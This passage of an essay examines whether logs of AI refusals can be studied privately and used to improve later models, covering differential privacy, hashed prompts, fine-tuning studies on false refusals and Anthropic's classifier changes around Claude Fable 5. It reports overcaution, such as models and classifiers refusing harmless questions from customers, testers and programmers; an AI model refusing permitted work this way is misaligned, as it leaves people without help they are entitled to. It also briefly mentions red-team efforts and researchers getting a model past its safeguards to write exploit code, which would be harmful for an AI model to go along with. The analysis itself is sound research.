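| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of topic clusters falls from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest, even though the strictest is still ten times looser than the 0.5 in the pharmacy's count. Liu and colleagues couldn't determine which topics went missing. Small, unusual ones seem most likely to disappear, and faulty instructions often produce small, unusual clusters.

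Model judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is limited evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored them separately, and the comparisons can't detect topics missing from Urania's summaries. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google paper that uses Urania to study requests to Gemini's image tool, cites the preference result as evidence of Urania's quality. Urania is a reasonable choice for finding broad trends in image requests, but not for finding a group as small as 40 pet owners whose requests were refused.

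Urania resists attack better than Clio's auditor. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version with ε set to 25, a value they consider too loose for real use, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 48% with Claude models. But Urania protects single conversations rather than people, so someone who rewords a refused request in ten separate conversations gets less protection than someone who asks once.

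Refusals pose a further problem because an analyst needs to count combinations of attributes. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several differentially private methods, notes that earlier work mostly releases a separate noisy tally for each attribute. One tally might show 240 questions about children's doses and another 600 refusals, but neither would show that 180 requests were in both groups. The pharmacy would have to request that combined count specifically.

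### Hashed prompts

Kamimura's proposed log format stores a hash of each prompt instead of the text. If a customer shows a regulator a request and claims that the assistant refused it, the regulator can hash the request and look for a match in the log.

Since even changing "4-year-old" to "four-year-old" produces an unrelated hash, the pharmacy's 180 refusals would look like 180 unrelated events.

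Hashing also gives users limited protection. Kamimura warns that someone with a list of likely prompts can hash each one and compare the results with the logged hashes. Two hundred medicines, 18 ages and 50 common phrasings make 180,000 possible questions, which a laptop can hash in about a second. A short, ordinary question about a child's medicine may therefore be exposed, though a long, unusual message is fairly safe. Hashed account numbers have the same weakness, because an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values.

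Mixing a secret key into each hash stops anyone without the key from guessing this way, but an outside auditor needs either the key or the company's help to check a match. Kamimura instead suggests controlling who can query the log and how often, and deleting entries after a set time. He also points out that times and session numbers can reveal a person's habits even if nobody recovers any prompts.

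### Invented test prompts

Once a company knows which topic has a problem, it can write its own examples. In the 2024 interview that Willison transcribed, an Anthropic researcher said the company used examples written by people and by a model, rather than actual conversations, to make Claude refuse less. Anthropic has since begun training on consumer chats, so this may no longer be its whole approach.

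The pharmacy could do the same with "the user asks how much fever syrup to give a young child". Tamkin and colleagues generated their artificial test conversations by having a model divide broad categories into narrower ones and write several prompts for each, randomly varying their length, tone and language. The pharmacy could test both the old and new versions of its system prompt on 240 such questions as often as it liked, and share the questions with its software supplier, without exposing any customer.

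Invented questions may not contain whatever caused the refusals. A model might write "What is the correct dose for a four-year-old?" while real parents write "she's burning up and I already gave her some at 6". Invented requests on dangerous subjects can be worse. Clio sorted 94% of ordinary artificial conversations correctly but only 84% of those on harmful topics, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to the model being evasive when it wrote the harmful ones.

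Comparing refusal rates can suggest whether the invented questions reproduce the problem, without anyone reading customers' messages. With the old system prompt, the assistant refused 75% of the real questions. If it also refuses about 75% of the invented ones, they probably contain the cause. If it refuses only 20%, the invented questions are missing something, and someone may have to read a few real ones to find out what.

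### Locks, access records and deletion

Some protections leave the text intact and restrict who can read it. Encryption keeps a thief who copies the log without its key from reading it, but it doesn't protect against an employee who has the key or a court order. Anthropic lets eligible organisations manage their own encryption keys, which gives them more control over data that Anthropic stores.

An access record, such as the tamper-proof one Anthropic keeps for retained conversations, shows who opened which conversation. It doesn't hide conversations from staff, but it can deter them from looking out of curiosity if someone checks it regularly. The record should also include the reason for each access, because a reviewer who opened 400 conversations in one day could have been investigating a problem or abusing their access.

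Of these measures, only deletion still works if the company becomes untrustworthy or later receives a court order. Deleting every copy and backup is hard, but the company can encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable. After that, the company can't run a better refusal detector on the old text or reopen a disputed case, though it can keep the counts.

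### Choosing protections for each purpose

To fix its instructions, the pharmacy needs exact counts and sometimes exact wording, but not names. Its own staff can work with pseudonyms and summaries, set a low minimum group size or none, and open a few conversations when the summaries don't explain a high refusal rate. Most of the testing can then use invented prompts instead of customers' messages. Adding noise to the counts would do little to protect customers, because the same staff can read the original messages. The pharmacy should add noise if the figures leave the company.

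Investigating misuse requires most of the detail that the other protections remove. An investigator has to know that the same account sent nine versions of a request, or that 300 accounts used one template. Summaries can lose the template, minimum group sizes can remove the group, and differential privacy is designed to obscure any individual's contribution. The remaining protections are restricted access, access records and prompt deletion. A company can also keep names hidden until a second person agrees that there is a reason to reveal them. No published technique removes the need for users to trust the people with access.

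An outside auditor can use counts with added noise to find where refusals are common, and send invented prompts to see how the assistant responds, without exposing any user. Aggregates alone can also support some research on refusals. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports an early finding by Oxford researchers, who never saw a conversation, that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed.

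But an auditor may not receive all the aggregates either. In the same programme, Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly those describing how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why, and publishing those methods would have been reckless. But an auditor checking whether refusals stop misuse would need those clusters most. The company could let that auditor read them on its premises, along with a sample of the underlying conversations, under the same access rules as its own staff.

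## Whether refusal data improves later models

A company can act on its refusal log by rewriting an instruction or policy, revising the classifier that blocked the requests, or training the model to reply differently. The fifth premise is that such changes make later behaviour better, not just more permissive. An operator can test a rewritten instruction by changing one clause and sending the same questions again, as the pharmacy did. Retraining is harder to test because it can also unintentionally change how the model responds to other requests.

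The most reliable evidence comes from experiments that train copies of one model on different data and keep everything else the same. They show that developers can greatly reduce false refusals, sometimes with little loss of safety. But researchers or models wrote the requests in these experiments, so the results don't show what a company's own refusal log would add.

### Rewriting the refusals a model learns from

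Developers often teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example requests and replies. In Safety-Tuned LLaMAs (2024), Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained this way may also reject harmless requests.

*Refuse without Refusal* examined the wording of the example replies as a possible cause. Most begin with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason. The researchers took 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' set and had a model rewrite the replies. One version kept the refusal and the reason, while another kept only the reason. In the reason-only version, the reply to someone who wants to make counterfeit money explains that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties, without an explicit refusal.

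The researchers added 1,024 ordinary examples to each version and fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used base models so that earlier instruction training wouldn't affect the results. They then tested the models on harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest and OKTest) and on harmful ones (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct). The results for two of the models are below. A partial answer to a harmless request counts as a false refusal.

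| Model | Replies in the safety examples | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OKTest | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal and reason | 61% | 59% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason only | 29% | 40% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason that names the requested act | 20% | 28% | 4% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal and reason | 51% | 45% | 1% | 0% |
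| Mistral-7B | Reason only | 25% | 23% | 4% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason that names the requested act | 17% | 15% | 6% | 8% |

Dropping the stock refusal roughly halved false refusals on XSTest. Naming the requested act, instead of writing "this kind of behavior", reduced them further.

Harmful answers became somewhat more common. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 requests, so Llama's rise from 2% to 6% could be chance, but Mistral's rate rose on both sets. The paper calls the loss of safety rare. That seems fair for Llama but too favorable for Mistral, which answered 6% to 8% of harmful requests after training on reasons that named the act. On four other sets, which include attempts to trick the model, the reason-only models did no worse on average than those trained on the usual replies.

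Suppose a product that runs the Mistral model receives 5,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that resemble them. At the XSTest rates, the reason-only version would prevent about 2,600 false refusals. It would also give 150 more harmful answers at the AdvBench rates, or 300 more at the MaliciousInstruct rates. An operator might accept the extra harmful answers if the harmful requests were mostly about petty fraud, but not if they were about nerve agents.

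The stock refusal seems to cause trouble partly because its wording never changes. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama's false refusals on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, almost as high as with the stock refusal. With 15 different wordings of the refusal, the rate was 45%. The researchers argue that a fixed opening encourages the model to react to superficial cues, such as the word "kill", instead of the meaning of the request. If so, a company shouldn't train directly on its logged refusals, since thousands of them may start with the same words.

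All the versions also used the same requests, so the improvement came entirely from the replies. A refusal log can supply requests, but someone still has to write better replies to them.

### Inventing requests that models refuse

XSTest contains harmless requests written by hand, while OR-Bench contains 80,000 generated by models. Both are only test sets and include no replies for a model to learn from. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, about 15,000 of them with replies for training.

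One model wrote requests meant to sound dangerous, and another judged whether each was actually dangerous. Several other models then tried to answer the requests, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of these models refused. A further model checked that each request was harmless, and people reviewed the requests in the test set. The resulting dataset resembles a refusal log that contains only false refusals.

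FalseReject fine-tuned five small models on 12,000 ordinary examples, then trained new copies on the same kind of data plus 1,300 examples from its own dataset. For Llama-3 8B, the share of acceptable replies to harmless requests rose from 45% to 65% on a difficult part of OR-Bench, and from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test. Safety barely changed across the five models and four sets of harmful requests. The share of safe replies fell in only two of the 20 comparisons, by one percentage point or less.

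The same approach also helped with the opposite fault, unsafe replies to harmful requests. After training on general reasoning examples, Llama-3 8B gave safe replies to only 17% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Adding FalseReject examples with written-out reasoning raised this to 100%, so the method does more than make models more permissive. The model still gave acceptable replies to nearly all harmless requests.

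The scoring probably makes these results look better than they are, though. A safe partial answer counts as a success whether the request is harmless or harmful, so a model that gave a cautious half-answer to everything would score 100% on both. The training replies encourage this style because they distinguish safe and unsafe readings of the request, help with the safe one and end with a caution. If a parent asked for a dose and got a general explanation of when medicines are safe, that reply might count as a success.

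The much larger gain on FalseReject's own test also suggests that the models partly learned what that test looks like. The OR-Bench figures need some caution because two models have the same scores as each other both before and after training, which looks like a copying error.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic uses artificial conversations to train the classifiers that guard its models. Staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block, and a model generates the conversations from it. One example rule in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Refused requests can influence this training if someone reads them and rewrites a rule in response. Anthropic can also use real traffic to measure how well the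 classifiers work.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the first version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's summary of the paper adds that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which it scored live traffic without affecting users.

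Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38 is an increase in refused conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of all requests, from a different period and model. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the classifier correctly flagged, although Anthropic's summary presents it as a rate for harmless requests.

The second paper contains a fairer comparison. The researchers built their own version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's refusal rate was about 32% lower. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needed less compute and resisted attacks better.

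Anthropic paid people to look for ways past the classifiers. They found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and one in the final system in 198,000. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four. If weaknesses turned up independently, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%, so luck could explain the difference. But these figures don't suggest that Anthropic reduced refusals by letting more harm through.

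An earlier comparison in the same paper was better designed because both systems had the same refusal rate, so neither could look safer just by refusing more. The researchers adjusted the older system and a new classifier until each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then compared how well they resisted attack. The new classifier had two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate. These numbers are again too small to be sure the difference is real.

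These classifiers were trained on artificial data, so their results don't show that training on refused requests helps. The researchers suggest that data more representative of real traffic could produce better classifiers.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it had deliberately made too cautious. The classifiers passed most biology and chemistry requests, and many cybersecurity requests, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

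That figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it isn't a false-refusal rate. It also averages over very different users. Someone writing marketing copy might never have triggered a classifier, while a biologist could have triggered one in almost every session.

A day after Fable 5 launched, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that the model was refusing customers' harmless questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

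Anthropic had one group of safeguards that limited help with developing advanced AI models, and users couldn't see them. It told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Until the change, operators probably couldn't record these interventions in a refusal log.

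Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic learned of this problem from requests that the model had answered, which a refusal log would not have contained. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but increased false refusals by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

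In August, Anthropic revised the biology classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now get more help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

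Anthropic's account suggests that the drop came from both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive policy. The company says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from risky ones. But in June, Anthropic had intended to block almost all biology, so many of the refusals at that time were not false by the definition used here. Narrowing what it wanted to block would have reduced fallbacks even without a more accurate classifier.

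Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for harm, but doesn't give a rate. If the old classifier had flagged 10,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful, and the new one flagged 1,500, the drop would be 85% whether those 1,500 included all 100 harmful requests or only 60.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology figure probably refers to the August revision rather than a further drop. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the cybersecurity improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. If a quarter of the interventions had been justified and all of those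 remained, 60% fewer false positives would mean 45% fewer interventions.

By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for early refusals in biology but not in cybersecurity, which suggests that the biology revision worked. But the billing rule depends on low "volumes" of false positives rather than low rates, and the volume would also fall if biologists stopped using the model.

It isn't clear how much refused requests contributed to any of this. At the launch, Anthropic said it would use the traffic it keeps for 30 days to help identify and reduce false positives, but not to train new Claude models. Staff may well have used that traffic to decide which harmless uses to add to the constitution. In its account of the August revision, Anthropic credits the rewritten rules, the experts and the new training data.

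### Comparing each model with the last

In the 2024 interview about Clio, Anthropic's staff also described using refusals to train the model itself, by commissioning new examples on topics where it refused too often. This approach is plausible because training on invented requests with good replies reduced false refusals in *FalseReject*. But the interview doesn't include refusal rates from before and after the training, so it's unclear how well the method worked.

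The effect is hard to isolate using system cards, the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models. These include tests of how often a model refuses harmless requests. Suppose one model refused 0.4% of them and its successor 0.1%. Commissioned examples would be only one possible cause of the drop, because the company would probably also have changed the model's size, general training data and safety training between the two releases. OpenAI, for example, changed its safety training when it began rewarding partial help instead of refusal.

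The test may also have changed, and the choice of test greatly affects the refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues, who created FalseReject, sent several sets of harmless requests to the same group of models. On average, the models refused 6% of the requests from OR-Bench, 12% of those from XSTest and 40% of those from FalseReject. A company could therefore appear to have reduced false refusals by moving to an easier test. Running the old and new models on the same test avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effects of different changes to training.

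Refusals may also rise for reasons unrelated to what a company has learned from its logs. In the system card covering Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic chose to block more probably harmless requests. A company could make its classifier more accurate and still refuse more often because the model itself has become more dangerous.

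### How acting on refusals can go wrong

A developer can easily reduce refusals by accepting more harmful answers, and the log may then look better in every respect. The general assistant in the earlier example refused 4,750 of 5,000 harmful requests and 4,975 harmless ones. Suppose that after retraining it refuses only 4,250 harmful requests and 995 harmless ones. The log is now just over half as long, and the share of mistaken refusals has fallen from 51% to 19%. But harmful answers, which the log leaves out, have tripled from 250 to 750. The developer has avoided about eight false refusals for each extra harmful answer, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm those answers do.

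The log over-represents persistent users, which can also give them too much influence on training. If 50 programmers are each refused ten times and 300 parents are each refused once, the programmers are 14% of the people but account for 500 of the 800 records. If the company commissioned training examples in proportion to the records, most would be about programming. Counting each person once per topic would correct this, though it wouldn't help people who have stopped asking.

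Complaints can have a similar bias. Axios describes the September changes to Fable's safeguards as a response to a major criticism from developers, and quotes the founder of a company whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Business customers can take their money elsewhere, so a company has a much stronger reason to listen to them than to a student whose biology question gets a weaker answer.

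Attackers also keep retrying refused requests, so a company that treated every frequently refused topic as an over-refusal could train its model to give in to attackers. Someone has to compare the requests with the policy before the model is trained on them.

About half of the general assistant's refusals were mistakes and the rest were justified. Labelling every logged refusal as correct behaviour would therefore make about half of the training labels wrong, and so would labelling every refusal as a mistake.

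Training a model on correct refusals can make it less likely to comply with harmless requests that share a word with the refused ones, as an experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* illustrates. The researchers trained a model on the 256 harmful requests with reason-only replies, but added a stock refusal to the roughly 51 replies whose requests contained the word "shoot". The model then complied with 72% of harmless requests containing that word, such as one about where to shoot a good photo, down from 88%. Compliance hardly changed for harmless requests containing "drug", "kill" or "steal", but it also fell for those containing "money". The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 50 requests per word. All the refusals in the training data were justified, so a log full of false refusals would presumably do more damage.

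Even if they were carefully labelled, refused requests alone would not include the harmful requests that the previous classifier had missed. A company training a new classifier would have to add a random sample of answered requests and any successful attacks that testers had found, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect of the log

None of this evidence shows whether training on a refusal log helps more than training on false refusals in general. A developer could measure the difference by training four copies of one model. Each copy would get the same number of examples, and the same people or model would write all the replies.

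| Added training examples | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | (Starting point) |
| Invented requests that sound harmful, on topics chosen without the log | The effect of training on likely false refusals |
| Invented requests on topics that the log shows the model often refuses | The value of the log for choosing topics |
| Real refused requests, which reviewers have checked against the policy | The value of users' own wording |

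The real requests should come only from users who have agreed to this use. The developer should also repeat the training several times with different random seeds, since two copies trained on the same data can differ by chance.

All four copies would then answer requests sent the following month by users whose conversations weren't used in the training. Reviewers would judge the replies against one fixed policy without knowing which copy wrote them. They would score partial answers separately, so that a copy couldn't do well by partly answering everything. The test would also need to include harmful requests, including attempts to trick the model and requests that fall just outside what the policy allows.

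The test would have to be large because both kinds of error are rare. Each copy would need to answer about 70,000 harmless requests for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false refusals from 0.5% to 0.4%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 6% would take about 8,000 harmful requests per copy. A judge model could screen the replies first, so that people check only the likely refusals and a sample of the rest. Before seeing any results, the developer should decide how large an increase in harmful answers it would accept.

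Testing a classifier takes a much smaller experiment. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same labelled requests, adjust both until they miss the same share of harmful ones, and compare how many harmless requests each blocks. For Fable 5's biology classifier, this comparison would show how much of the 85% drop came from better accuracy and how much from a more permissive policy.

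The most important comparison in the experiment with four copies would be between choosing topics from the log and choosing them without it. If using the log works better and harmful answers don't increase, the fifth premise would have direct support. If both approaches work equally well, developers could use invented requests to reduce false refusals, and improving the model would be a weaker reason to keep the text of users' requests.
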